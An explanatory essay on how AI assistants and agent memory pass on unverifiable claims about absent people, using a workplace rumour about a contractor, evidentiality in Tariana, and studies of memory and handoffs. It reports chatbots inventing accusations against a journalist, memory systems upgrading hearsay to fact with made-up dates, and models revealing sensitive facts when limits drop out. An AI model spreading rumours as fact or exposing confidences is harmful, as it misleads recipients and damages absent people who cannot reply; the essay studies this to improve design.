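# How an AI should pass on claims about other people that it cannot verify

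## What relaying a claim involves and how it goes wrong

An AI assistant relays a claim when it passes on what someone else said rather than making the claim itself. Office assistants do this whenever they answer a question from old messages, and so do agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Many of these claims are about other people, and the assistant usually can't check them because it has only what somebody typed.

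For example, the staff of a firm might share an AI assistant. Priya, an employee, tells it that her colleague Sam heard that a client had dropped a contractor named Marek for padding invoices. Later Priya's manager, Jo, asks the assistant what it knows about Marek. Priya is the source of the claim, Jo is the recipient and Marek is the subject. Priya heard the claim from Sam, who heard it from someone whose name the assistant doesn't have.

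Marek is absent throughout. In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) define gossip as involving the same three parties, a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. They add that the information must go beyond common knowledge and typically concerns the breach of some norm. The story about Marek fits this definition. His absence matters because he is the person best placed to correct the story. He may know that the client left over a late delivery, or that the story is about another contractor, but he can't object because he doesn't hear it.

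Something similar happened to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who in 2023 published an account of an unsettling conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Friends and readers later sent him screenshots of other companies' chatbots disparaging him. AI researchers thought online discussion of the episode had probably entered the training data of these unrelated models. Krueger and Osler stress that Roose learnt of the disparagement only because those people told him. He is well known enough that people were curious to ask chatbots about him, but a contractor who has lost one client has no such readership to ask and report back.

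### Who stands behind the claim

Priya's message contains three claims, each nested inside the next: that Marek padded invoices, that a client dropped him for doing so, and that Sam heard this had happened. An outer claim can be true even if the claims inside it are false. For example, a client may drop a contractor over invoices that were correct.

Only the outermost claim, Priya's statement about Sam, has an identified person behind it. If the firm's log ties the message to her account, her statement is an attested claim, meaning that an identified party has put their name to it in a way others can check. Attestation proves who said something, but not whether it is true. The claim about the invoices is unattested because no identified party stands behind it. A signed letter from the client would make it attested, but the client could still be wrong.

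Claims also differ in how close the speaker was to the fact. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a test of how AI research agents handle their sources, defines testimony as a report from a source that directly established the fact, and hearsay as a report that passed through at least one intermediary who did not directly establish it. Jiao, Liao and Sun point out that "X told me" fits either case. If Sam spoke to Priya directly, her message is testimony about what Sam said and hearsay about what Marek did.

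To tell the two apart, the assistant needs the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. Provenance affects the claim's evidential status, which is how well supported it is. A claim may be observed, reported, rumoured, inferred or verified. The story about Marek's invoices reached the assistant as a rumour and remains one.

### Languages that require a source

English lets a speaker leave all of this out. Priya could have typed only "Marek pads his invoices", which is a complete sentence. Aikhenvald (2004), in a survey with examples from over 500 languages, describes grammars that require every statement to specify the type of evidence behind it, such as whether the speaker saw the event, heard it, inferred it or learnt of it from someone else. Linguists call this evidentiality. Some systems distinguish only two types of evidence, while others distinguish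 six or more. English has optional phrases such as "they say" and "I hear that", but they don't form a grammatical system.

Tariana, an Arawak language of north-west Amazonia, has five markers that show how a speaker knows something. Aikhenvald, in *Tenets of the 'unseen'*, illustrates them with an uncle and some fried chicken. A speaker who watches the uncle frying the chicken uses the visual marker, and one who only smells it uses the non-visual marker. A speaker who sees grease on the uncle's hands uses the inferred marker. One who reasons that the uncle can afford chicken and looks as if he has eaten well uses the assumed marker, and one who heard about it from somebody else uses the reported marker. Speakers choose carefully because the wrong marker can get them accused of incompetence or even sorcery.

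A Tariana speaker in Priya's place would have to mark the story as reported, and so would the next person to repeat it. Jo would still lack information she needs, because the marker doesn't identify the source or distinguish second-hand from third-hand information. The marker also differs from a hedge, a word or phrase such as "possibly" that marks a claim as less than certain. Aikhenvald treats evidentiality as a category separate from the expression of likelihood, and the distinction is useful in English too. An English speaker can give a claim's origin ("Sam heard it") without saying how confident they are in it, or express uncertainty ("Marek may have padded invoices") without giving the origin.

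In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) connects the grammar to AI memory. Software that shortens text can delete an optional word but not an obligatory slot, so a system built on English has to create its own obligatory slot.

### Believing what one is told and passing it on

Philosophers have long debated whether Jo may believe what she hears. They use "testimony" in a wider sense that includes second-hand reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on other testimony. Their opponents, including Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady, hold that the hearer has a presumptive right to believe, which she loses if she has good reason for doubt. Critics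 of the presumptive right object that it would justify believing a random blogger, while critics of reductionism object that it would make it hard to justify a traveller's trust in a stranger's directions. Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position, on which the hearer needs some positive reasons and the speaker must in fact be reliable. On rumour specifically, David Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, finds the usual arguments against belief extremely weak.

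The disagreement between the camps makes little difference to Jo. If she needs reasons to trust the speaker, she has to know who the speaker is. If she may believe the claim until she has a reason to doubt it, the fact that Sam only heard the story might be such a reason. An assistant that leaves out Priya and Sam withholds information she needs on either view.

Philosophers also disagree about what a speaker needs before passing something on. Lackey describes a teacher who believes the biblical creation story but teaches evolution because she keeps her faith out of the classroom. Her pupils learn evolution from someone who does not believe it, and Lackey concludes that what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable. On that view, we can ask whether Jo can learn from an AI assistant without first settling whether it believes anything. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book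 *Learning from Words*, accepts the example but doubts that a speaker's beliefs are irrelevant, since pupils who found out why their teacher rejects the lesson might come to reject it too.

Lackey is stricter with experts. In one of her cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on the word of a competent medical student who reviewed the scans. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey allows that the doctor knows it. She still thinks it improper to state it flatly, because an oncologist should be able to explain the diagnosis at least in part. Bird and Hills (2024) disagree in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, arguing that a family doctor who passes on a laboratory's finding of anaemia does nothing wrong, and that medicine and science could not function if experts asserted only what they had examined themselves. They suggest that when a second-hand answer does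 seem improper, the reason may be the relationship between the parties. For example, a committee that summons an expert on an important question expects the expert to apply their own expertise to it.

Their explanation applies to the office better than Lackey's rule does. Nobody minds if the assistant passes on a meeting time it heard from someone else. But if Jo asks whether a contractor is honest, she may assume the assistant has checked contracts and payment records before answering. An unqualified answer then misleads her about its basis, even if the rumour behind it is true.

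### Accuracy about the source and accuracy about the world

Suppose Priya had typed, without qualification, that Marek padded invoices. If the assistant told Jo "Priya says that Marek padded invoices", the sentence would be true even if Marek had never overcharged anyone, because it reports what Priya said. But if the assistant told Jo that Priya had seen the invoices, it would misreport Priya, even if Marek later confessed.

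The assistant is not equally able to meet these two standards. It can check its accuracy about the source if it still has Priya's message to compare with its answer. Without access to the invoices, it has no way to check its accuracy about the world, so the most it can aim for is calibration, a match between the confidence it expresses and how often such claims prove true.

The second standard still matters when the first is met, because Jo will act on what she comes to believe about Marek. Courts also often hold people liable for repeating a false accusation, even when they name its source correctly.

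In the actual example, "Priya says that Marek padded invoices" falls short on the first standard too, because Priya reported only what Sam had heard. A faithful answer would be: "Priya mentioned that Sam had heard that a client dropped Marek for padding invoices. She did not name the client or Sam's source, and I have found nothing that confirms it."

### Four ways to get it wrong

The assistant might tell Jo something that nobody told it, such as that Marek overcharged the client by £40,000 or that he has a history of fraud. The second is more likely, because it looks like a reasonable conclusion from the story. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) examined a labelled collection of entries that AI systems had written to memory, and 27 of the 29 bad entries contained something fabricated or inferred. Chatbots also invented some of what they wrote about Roose. As far as Krueger and Osler know, no human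 commentator had accused him of manipulating the Bing chatbot, so the chatbots had no such accusation to relay.

The assistant might name the wrong source. If it tells Jo that the story came from Sam's colleague Anna, the story itself is unchanged, but Jo will take her questions to the wrong person and Anna will have to answer for an accusation she never made. If it names the client as the source, Jo will think she has a first-hand account.

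The assistant might attach the claim to the wrong person. The firm may use two contractors called Marek, and the assistant files the story under the one who has never lost a client. Or it might mix up the roles in Priya's sentence and report that Sam padded invoices. Tracing the claim to its source would not expose this mistake at once, since Priya would confirm that she had passed on such a story.

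The remaining error, upgrading, is harder to see. An assistant upgrades a claim when it passes the claim on as better supported than it was when it arrived. For example, the assistant tells Jo, "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices." The wording, the people and the event all match Priya's message, but the assistant has left out that Sam only heard this. The change can also happen gradually, from "Sam heard" to "Sam reports" to the bare statement, with no single step that looks false.

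In Kwon's example, a user tells an agent that someone said Alice was promoted that morning. The memory system stores, as a dated fact, that Alice now has administrator status, and a later step grants her access she never had. Kwon classes this as a loss of standing with nothing hallucinated, and notes that a metric for factual accuracy would pass such a rewrite. But the memory system did add something, since a promotion need not bring administrator rights. Kwon is still right about metrics, because a test that checks only whether the claim itself survived will not detect that it used to be hearsay.

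Some models make this mistake much more often than others. Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models stories in which a witness tells a second person, who tells a third, and so on for up to six steps, and asked how each person came to know the fact. Four models made no errors and a fifth made one. Five others labelled relayed reports as first-hand testimony. GPT-4o-mini did so for 41 of 60 relayed reports even when the text listed who had told whom, and GPT-4o did worse with that list than with the same facts in shuffled sentences. The remaining two models made the opposite mistake and labelled first-hand testimony as hearsay, which also misreports the claim. If the client's accountant had checked the invoices and then written to the firm, Jo would want to know that the claim was more than a rumour.

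### Memory and handoffs

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it saves something. Saving every word is expensive because a model costs more to run when it has more text to read, so agent memory usually stores something shorter. Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* describes systems that store summaries, systems that extract standalone facts when they write to memory, and systems that collect observations and periodically condense them into more general conclusions.

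In the example, a memory component would reduce Priya's message to a line or two under Marek's name, and the assistant would retrieve that entry when Jo asks. It may never look at the original message again. If Priya wrote the next day that Sam had confused two contractors, the correction would help Jo only if the stored entry were updated. Hedges also tend to be lost when the entry is written, and *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) finds that hearsay can be recorded as settled fact at this step even without an attacker.

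Agents also divide work among themselves. One searches the firm's messages and another drafts the reply to Jo, and the second may see only the text or record that the first leaves for it, called the handoff. Jiao and colleagues tested this arrangement with sets of web pages on fictional subjects, where each set traced back to a single weak origin. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weakness in 97 of 100 cases. When it had to answer only from its own written briefing, it presented the claim as established in 76 of 100. With its own label attached to the briefing, that figure fell to 3. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the strongest models in the study did much better at answering from the pages themselves. Still, GPT-4o had judged the evidence correctly, and its ordinary prose summary did not convey that judgement to the next step.

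This lengthens the chain for Jo. The story passed from an unnamed person to Sam and then to Priya, and it may also pass through a memory component, a searching agent and a drafting agent before Jo reads it. Each of these can make any of the four errors, and each after the first works from what the previous one wrote.

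## Recording a claim so that its source survives

When Priya's message arrives, the assistant has her exact words, her account name and the time she wrote, but later steps may have only the stored entry. *Manufactured Confidence* therefore applies its remedy when the claim is recorded, although it treats careful recording as necessary but not sufficient.

### What to write down

A record should give the claim, who said it, how they know, how certain they were and the date the claim held. Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* proposes labelled fields for four of these. It has none for how the source knows, which a Tariana speaker can't leave out and which separates a witness from someone repeating a story. With that field added, the record for Marek would look like this:

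| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A client dropped a contractor named Marek for padding invoices. |
| Who said it | Priya, in a message to the assistant. She had it from Sam. Sam's source: not named. |
| How they know | Priya heard it from Sam, who heard it from someone else. Neither claims to have seen the invoices or spoken to the client. |
| How certain they were | Rumour. Priya did not say whether she believes it. |
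| Date it held | Not given. Priya wrote on 12 October 2026. |

"Not named" and "not given" are better than blanks, because a blank could mean that the software failed to copy something Priya did supply. Software may also fill a blank with a guess. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon ran mem0, a memory system for AI agents, on short pieces of hearsay, including a rumour that Alice now had administrator access after a reorganisation. mem0 stored that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". It left out that this was a rumour and added a date that nobody had supplied. In Marek's case, if software copied the date of Priya's message into the last field, a reader could conclude that the client dropped him in October.

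The certainty field records how confident the source is. The assistant may form its own estimate of whether the story is true, but that estimate should be recorded separately so that a later step doesn't treat it as something Priya said. The claim field also needs the firm's contractor identifier for Marek, or a note that Priya didn't make clear which Marek she meant.

Ordinary memory software often requires much less. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) prints the instructions given to its extraction model. They require a concise statement of each fact, the speakers it is about, and a type such as "event" or "opinion". They include a warning that any missed fact is lost forever, but no field for who said something or how sure they were. A model could follow these instructions perfectly and store "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices" as an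 event.

### What an attestation adds

A digital signature would be stronger evidence that Priya made the statement than the firm's log, which an administrator could edit. Priya's software signs the message with a private key that only she should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from her key and that nobody has changed the text since.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for signed claims called verifiable credentials. An issuer signs one or more claims about a subject and gives the credential to a holder, who shows it to a verifier. For example, a former client could issue Marek a credential stating that he completed a contract and that the client accepted all his invoices. Marek would keep it and show it to Jo, who could check the signature without phoning the client. A credential can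 also carry an expiry date and point to a list where the issuer marks withdrawn credentials, so Jo could check whether the client had withdrawn the statement.

Under the standard, verification shows only that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. A client who never examined the invoices could sign the same credential. Priya's signature likewise doesn't show that Sam told her the story, or that Sam's source had any way of knowing. It doesn't even show that Priya typed the message, since a colleague might have used her unlocked computer. The record should therefore keep proof of identity separate from the status of the claim. If the claim is marked only "verified", a later reader could mistake a check on Priya's account for a check on Marek's invoices.

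A signature also applies only to the exact text signed. If the memory component condenses Priya's message into one line, her signature doesn't cover that line. The component could sign the line, but that would prove only that the component wrote it. To use Priya's signature, the assistant has to trace the line back to her original message.

The W3C's PROV standard, published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for recording that link. It distinguishes entities (such as a message or a memory entry), activities (such as summarising) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In Marek's case, a PROV record would connect the memory entry to the message the component derived it from, and the message to Priya. PROV also has relations for quotation and for a primary source, so a record can show whether an entry copies Priya's words or paraphrases them. It has no standard field for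 how certain she was, and it doesn't protect the record from forgery. Priya's account would also still be the only source for everything that happened before her message.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on PROV and surveys 71 works on tracing what AI agents do. It distinguishes what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. So even a perfect trace from Jo's answer back to Priya's message would not be evidence about the invoices. The survey also found few reports of traces that were attested or protected against tampering. It gathered works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some.

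### How memory systems lose a claim's status

*Explicit, Not Longer* builds on a collection of memory entries that Kwon assembled for *FACTWASH*. The business entries came from the Enron emails, a large public archive of a failed energy company's correspondence. Kwon selected threads with quoted or forwarded text, had a model extract 1,415 candidate memories from them, and labelled a sample of 101 without seeing the results of the automatic checks. Of the 94 entries with usable labels, 29 were marked as bad, meaning that they would mislead a later reader. Only 2 of the 29 (7%) had lost a hedge, an attribution or some other limit on the claim. The rest were the inventions and inferences mentioned earlier. For example, one entry recorded that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the email had only asked them whether logistics could build a report.

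The result differed for conversations containing hearsay, where 11 of 20 sampled bad entries (55%) had lost the claim's status. Both percentages are shares of the entries Kwon had already judged bad. *Explicit, Not Longer* restates them as shares of all entries, which makes the loss sound much more common than the data show. Kwon wrote these conversations to contain hearsay and treats 55% as an upper limit for that setting. One person labelled the entries and agreed with himself on 28 of 40 when he labelled them again, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

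The test of mem0 used ten hedged pieces of hearsay. mem0 stored eight entries, and Kwon's automatic checks flagged five of them for losing something. The checks also wrongly flagged one of five entries from confidently sourced statements, so the count of five flagged entries is approximate.

Priya's message is more like the conversations than the emails, and a source field addresses the error that was common in the conversations. It would not have helped with Lynn and Steve, because the model invented their relationship, and only a comparison with the original email would reveal that.

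### Labelled fields and bracketed asides

Kwon first tried to repair entries after the loss. In a pilot with ten notes, a checker found what was missing and asked the model to put it back. The model repaired eight notes and used 23.4% more input, but no final verdict changed. It usually restored the status in brackets, as in "(per informal report)", and the next round of shortening removed it. Four notes happened to have the status on a labelled line instead, and it survived in three of them. This suggested that the format mattered, though eight notes were far too few to show it.

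The main experiment in *Explicit, Not Longer* tested the format. Kwon wrote 60 claims in seven subject areas, including medicine, news and scheduling, and gave each a source and a level of certainty. Each claim appeared in two forms. For the claim about Marek, the first would be "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices (per Sam; rumour)", and the second would put "SOURCE: Sam" and "CERTAINTY: rumour" on separate lines below the claim.

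A model then shortened each version together with seven filler notes on matters such as meeting times. The eight notes had to fit into 25 words in one condition and 12 in the other. Both versions of a claim had the same filler in the same order. Kwon ran each combination three times, giving 360 matched pairs per model. A model given only the shortened memory then judged whether the memory presented the claim as established, presented it as qualified, or left it out.

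With Claude Haiku 4.5, the claim's status survived in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with bracketed asides. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Labelled fields did better on 37 claims and worse on 2 with Haiku, and better on 30 and worse on 8 with Sonnet. The other claims tied, mostly because the status did not survive the 12-word limit in either format.

Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction and a decision rule before running them on Haiku. The result was 28.6% against 13.1%, with 38 claims favouring the labels and one favouring the brackets. This makes it unlikely that the first result came from choosing claims after seeing which ones worked. However, Kwon wrote both sets, and both models are now-old Anthropic models.

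Labels helped keep claims qualified and also helped keep them in memory. At 25 words, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. The difference in how often it dropped them was smaller, at 52% for bracketed claims and 45% for labelled ones. Labelled claims were also more likely to stay in memory at 12 words. For Marek, having an accusation stored as fact is worse than having it dropped, since Jo might act on it.

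#### Labels, wording and length

Unlike a bracketed aside, a labelled record names its parts and puts them on separate lines, and it is 12 characters longer. To separate the effects of these differences, Kwon tested four more formats that changed them in steps. One removed the labels but kept the lines, and another kept the brackets unchanged and added an irrelevant sentence. The table gives the change in survival, in percentage points, that each change produced.

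| What changed | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Removing the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Stating the status in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Putting the status on its own lines, without labels | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Adding irrelevant text | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels produced a clear gain on both models, and extra length helped on neither. Kwon does not conclude that length does harm, because a second scoring method, which used word matching instead of a model, put the Sonnet figure at +5.8. However, word matching didn't count a label such as "CERTAINTY: rumor" as a sign of doubt, and it showed almost no benefit from labels. The evidence on the effect of labels alone therefore rests on model judges. The evidence that the full record works better than the bracketed aside is stronger, because the record also scored higher under word matching.

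Full sentences such as "This came from Sam. It is a rumour." did about as well as the labelled record on both models, although the data can't establish that they are equivalent. The labelled record is easier to check because a program can test whether the source field is empty when the original names a speaker, whether the date is missing when the original gives one, and whether the certainty field is marked "asserted" when the original hedges. With ordinary prose, the program has to recognise every way of attributing a statement. Kwon's word list for *FACTWASH* found only 49% of the attributions that other researchers had annotated in news articles.

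Such a program can still miss a wrong value. If the memory component filled in "asserted" for Priya's story and the checker failed to recognise "Sam heard" as a hedge, the record would pass. Kwon considers this error worse than an empty field. In a pilot of ten notes, a model asked to use the format completed every field and marked eight of the sources as rumour or hedged. The result is encouraging, but ten notes are too few to estimate how often real systems would get the value wrong.

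#### When sources disagree

Three of the six claims on which labels did worst had conflicting sources. In one, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. The label format has one source field, so the record had to compress both accounts into a single clause. The disagreement was easier to fit in a bracketed aside.

Marek's record would have this problem if someone from the client's office wrote that he had lost the contract over a late delivery. Putting "Sam: invoices; client: late delivery" in one field would also hide that the person from the client's office was closer to the event. Kwon suggests allowing several attributions but has not tested this. Separate, linked records would let each account keep its own source, basis and date, but the summariser would have to preserve the link.

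#### The withdrawn claims

Kwon lists nine claims that he made in earlier drafts and later withdrew, three of which had been the paper's headline. Two came from an early version that tested only ten claims, all about office projects. That version suggested that the advantage of labels disappeared when he counted by claim, and that it depended on the model family. Sonnet 4.5 gained 3.7 points on those ten claims and 15.3 on the larger set.

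The former headline claims were that labels were not the cause, that the grammar of the aside was the cause, and that labels helped most where the shortening model was weakest. Kwon had also written that the longer record was more likely to drop out of memory, that its advantage grew steadily as space shrank, and that the model judge understated the effect. The ninth claim was that an automatic consistency check kept the paper from repeating claims he had withdrawn, but the check had compared the numbers with the data and missed six contradictions in the prose.

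The scoring software also had a fault. When a memory contained two signs of doubt, the judge's reply sometimes broke the expected format, and the software counted it as a loss. In an early run, this inflated an advantage of 4.0 points to 9.3. Kwon fixed the fault before the 60-claim experiments. The main comparison has held up under a good deal of checking, but the history is a reason to distrust any explanation of why.

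Even with a label, a claim's status disappeared about 70% of the time on Haiku under these tight limits. At looser limits, fewer claims lost their status to begin with, and Kwon claims no benefit from labels. A builder who can exempt the record from shortening doesn't need to rely on labels surviving it.

### Keeping the original words

The simplest way to preserve a claim's source is to store the conversation itself. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) finds that extracted facts are easier to search than raw dialogue, but that a system which keeps only the facts permanently loses detail. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared a system that stored a transcript in overlapping 512-character chunks with one that used a model to extract typed records, each with a supporting quotation and the speaker's role. The verbatim chunks did better, and storing them required no model.

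The cost of keeping whole conversations comes when the assistant has to read them to answer. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), a model that read whole conversations processed about 101,600 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, while a memory of extracted facts supplied about 2,900. Reading everything gave better recall on most of the benchmarks, but its cost rose in proportion to the length of the history. The gap in recall was smaller for stable information such as preferences, where the extracted facts slightly outperformed one of the models that read everything.

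A system can also keep both the full record and a summary, and link them. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, which stores the full log in fixed pages and writes short summaries that link to those pages. When a question arrives, a small model reads the relevant summaries and classifies them as sufficient or insufficient. If they are insufficient, the system opens the linked pages. In the paper's example, a summary has reduced a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", so the system needs the linked page to answer whether a snack is safe.

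TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, compared with 87.3% for reading the log every time and 75.5% for using summaries alone. It took 6.8 seconds per question, compared with 17.2 for reading the log every time. Zhu and colleagues report that it used 54% fewer input tokens, but this leaves out the tokens that the small model reads to make its choice. With those included, the reduction is about 46%. When the system opened the log, the links raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%.

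The small model caught only 71.7% of the questions that needed the log. It was trained to open the log when a summary lacked a needed attribution, as a summary of Priya's message might. But "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices" looks like a complete answer to Jo's question, with no sign that an attribution is missing. For claims about people, a fixed rule to open the original message before answering would be safer than leaving the choice to a classifier. The assistant would have to read one message, which takes far less work than reading the whole history.

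#### Typed memory

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a system that stores three kinds of memory entry: verbatim spans of the conversation, cues such as names and dates that help to find them, and claims that a model writes from those spans. Every claim must point to at least one span. A search may find any kind of entry, but only claims and the material attached to them reach the model that answers. That model has instructions to say so if the evidence is insufficient.

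MEMIR averaged 48.3 on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about very long dialogues, and the next best system averaged 40.7. On questions that required resolving contradictions, MEMIR scored 32.3 against 20.6. It did worse than some other systems on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, scoring 70.2 when the best system scored 74.8. Writing so many kinds of entry also takes extra computation, and Jin and colleagues don't report how much.

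These benchmarks test recall, not hearsay. MEMIR requires text behind each claim, and Priya's message is text, so the system could store "A client dropped Marek for padding invoices" as a supported claim with a correct pointer to her words. Someone who followed the pointer could discover that the claim was hearsay, but someone who read only the claim could not. MEMIR would also need Kwon's certainty field or a field for how the source knows.

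Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe their company's product, which stores every item with its origin, its creation time and a pointer to evidence. The origin shows, for instance, whether the item came from a dialogue or a document, or was inferred by the system. This would distinguish Priya's message from the system's own conclusion about Marek, but the label "dialogue" doesn't distinguish an eyewitness account from gossip. An answer may cite only items that the system opened while preparing it, which Zhu and Wu say rules out fabrication by design. The restriction does prevent citations to unopened items, but it can't by itself prevent the system from opening Priya's message and misreporting it.

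Zhu and Wu's comparison of competing products shows how easily an update can erase a source. They report that mem0 loses the record of where a fact came from when it overwrites the fact, and that Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them. They say Zep marks an outdated link as invalid instead of deleting it, and keeps the link's connection to the conversation. Zhu and Wu sell a rival system, so a buyer should check how each product currently behaves.

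### Limits on use

Priya might have added, "Please don't tell Jo that this came from Sam." A record that kept Sam's name but lost the request would expose him. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested how well such limits survive a handoff. They wrote 36 short workplace scenarios, each with facts the next agent needed and two phrases about how to treat the information. Some phrases limited who could be told or forbade a disclosure. Others were hedges, such as "not confirmed", or marked something as private, such as "Alex told me this privately".

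A model judge scored how well each phrase and fact was preserved, from 0 for absent to 1 for preserved. In ordinary handoffs, the phrases scored 0.95 with GPT-5-mini, 0.88 with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.92 with Qwen3-32B. When the handoff was limited to 25 words, those scores fell to 0.69, 0.58 and 0.56, while the facts stayed at 0.97 or above. Between a quarter and two fifths of the phrases were missing entirely, depending on the model, but none of the facts were.

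Fixed fields gave mixed results here. With no tight word limit, a handoff with separate fields for facts and limits preserved the phrases slightly better than free text on DeepSeek and slightly worse on GPT-5-mini. Under the tight word limits, relabelling the phrases from "context" to "instructions" changed little, and not always for the better. These results show that a heading alone can't be relied on to protect the text under it. They don't contradict Kwon, who compared labels with brackets under tight word limits.

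The wording of a surviving limit also mattered. Wang and colleagues gave models a sensitive fact with different phrases attached and counted how many of 48 outputs revealed it. GPT-5-mini revealed it in 44 outputs with no phrase, 35 with "use discretion", 6 with "Please consider not disclosing", and 2 with an explicit statement that the information was confidential. DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same sharp drop between "use discretion" and "Please consider not disclosing". Priya's record should therefore read "Do not tell Jo that this came from Sam" rather than "sensitive".

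Listing the permitted audience beside each fact worked better still. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek revealed nothing in 48 outputs, and Qwen revealed something in 4. But people had prepared those lists. When Wang and colleagues made 30% of the audience labels wrong, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 11 outputs and DeepSeek in 15. Their experiments don't show how accurately a model could produce such a list from a message like Priya's. A builder also can't expect later agents to supply a missing limit. In a review of 40 handoffs whose originals contained no limit, only 3 added any caution about the sensitive fact.

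### Summaries of summaries

Many agents keep a running summary and update it as they work, so each version comes from the one before. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this hurts performance, using 56 small text games whose rules the agent had to discover. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse when passing notes. The eighth agent typically played about as well as the single agent had after three or four games.

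Liu then let each writer read the complete record of earlier games before writing its note, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models, and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 60% of its loss. Most of the strong models' loss had come from working from the previous note, not from the length limit.

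Better instructions didn't have the same effect. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open barely changed its score. Labels can protect information the writer has, but not restore what an earlier writer dropped. In notes from the two strongest models, a correct statement was still correct in the next note almost nine times in ten. A missing fact appeared in the next note only about one time in seven, and a wrong statement was repeated about half the time or more.

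Liu's agents often failed to pass on a game rule because they hadn't yet worked it out, whereas Priya named her source in her message, so the summariser only has to copy it. A closer parallel to the game rules is a pattern that appears only across several messages. Suppose Anna and another colleague later tell the assistant the same story about Marek, and both heard it from Sam. A running summary might record that three colleagues have now raised concerns about Marek's invoices. If the assistant goes back to the three messages, it can find Sam's name in each of them.

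## Weighing the source and counting independent reports

Three colleagues have now told the assistant that Marek padded invoices, and all three heard the story from Sam. How much this should raise Jo's suspicion depends on how reliable Sam is and how many of the reports are independent. Basic probability theory shows how much each factor matters.

### What independent reports add

Suppose that 5% of contractors pad their invoices, and that a colleague is four times as likely to report a guilty contractor as an innocent one. Before any report, the odds that Marek, one of these contractors, is guilty are 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies those odds by four for each independent report. One report raises them to 4 to 19, or about a 17% chance. Marek is now more likely to be guilty than the average contractor, but he is still probably innocent.

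A second independent report raises the odds to 16 to 19, a 46% chance that the claim is true. With three independent reports the chance is 77%, and with five it is 98%. But if five colleagues all repeat one report, the chance stays at 17%, because they would repeat the story just as readily if it were false.

Two reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether Marek is guilty, learning of one doesn't make the other more likely. Reports from two people who share a desk can be independent if each person checked different invoices and reached a conclusion alone. But even people who have never met can give reports that aren't independent, for example if both read the same wrongly scanned invoice.

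These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often this firm's rumours are true. If only 1% of contractors padded their invoices, one report would give a 4% chance that the accused contractor did. But an assistant that counts repetitions as evidence can still go badly wrong, as the gap between 17% and 98% shows.

### How a chain weakens a report

Priya's report is second-hand at best. To see how relaying affects its weight, suppose a witness who has seen the invoices reports guilt with probability 0.8 if Marek is guilty and 0.2 if he is innocent, a ratio of 4, as before. Each person who relays the report repeats it faithfully with probability 0.8. Otherwise, they report guilt with probability 0.3, whatever they heard.

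If Marek is guilty, the first person to relay the report accuses him with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If he is innocent, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the next step.

| Who tells the assistant | Accusation if guilty | Accusation if innocent | Ratio | Chance that Marek is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The witness | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 17% |
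| Someone who heard the witness | 0.70 | 0.22 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Someone one step further away | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2.6 | 12% |

Priya's report belongs in the bottom row only if Sam's unnamed source had seen the invoices. If the source had heard the story from someone else, Priya's report is weaker evidence. With enough retellings, the ratio approaches 1 and Jo learns almost nothing from the accusation.

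The ratio falls because people sometimes produce an accusation by mistake. If they only forgot the story, both probabilities would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay at 4. Similarly, a software memory component makes the rumours it passes on less credible if it sometimes turns a vague complaint into an accusation, but not if it only loses some rumours.

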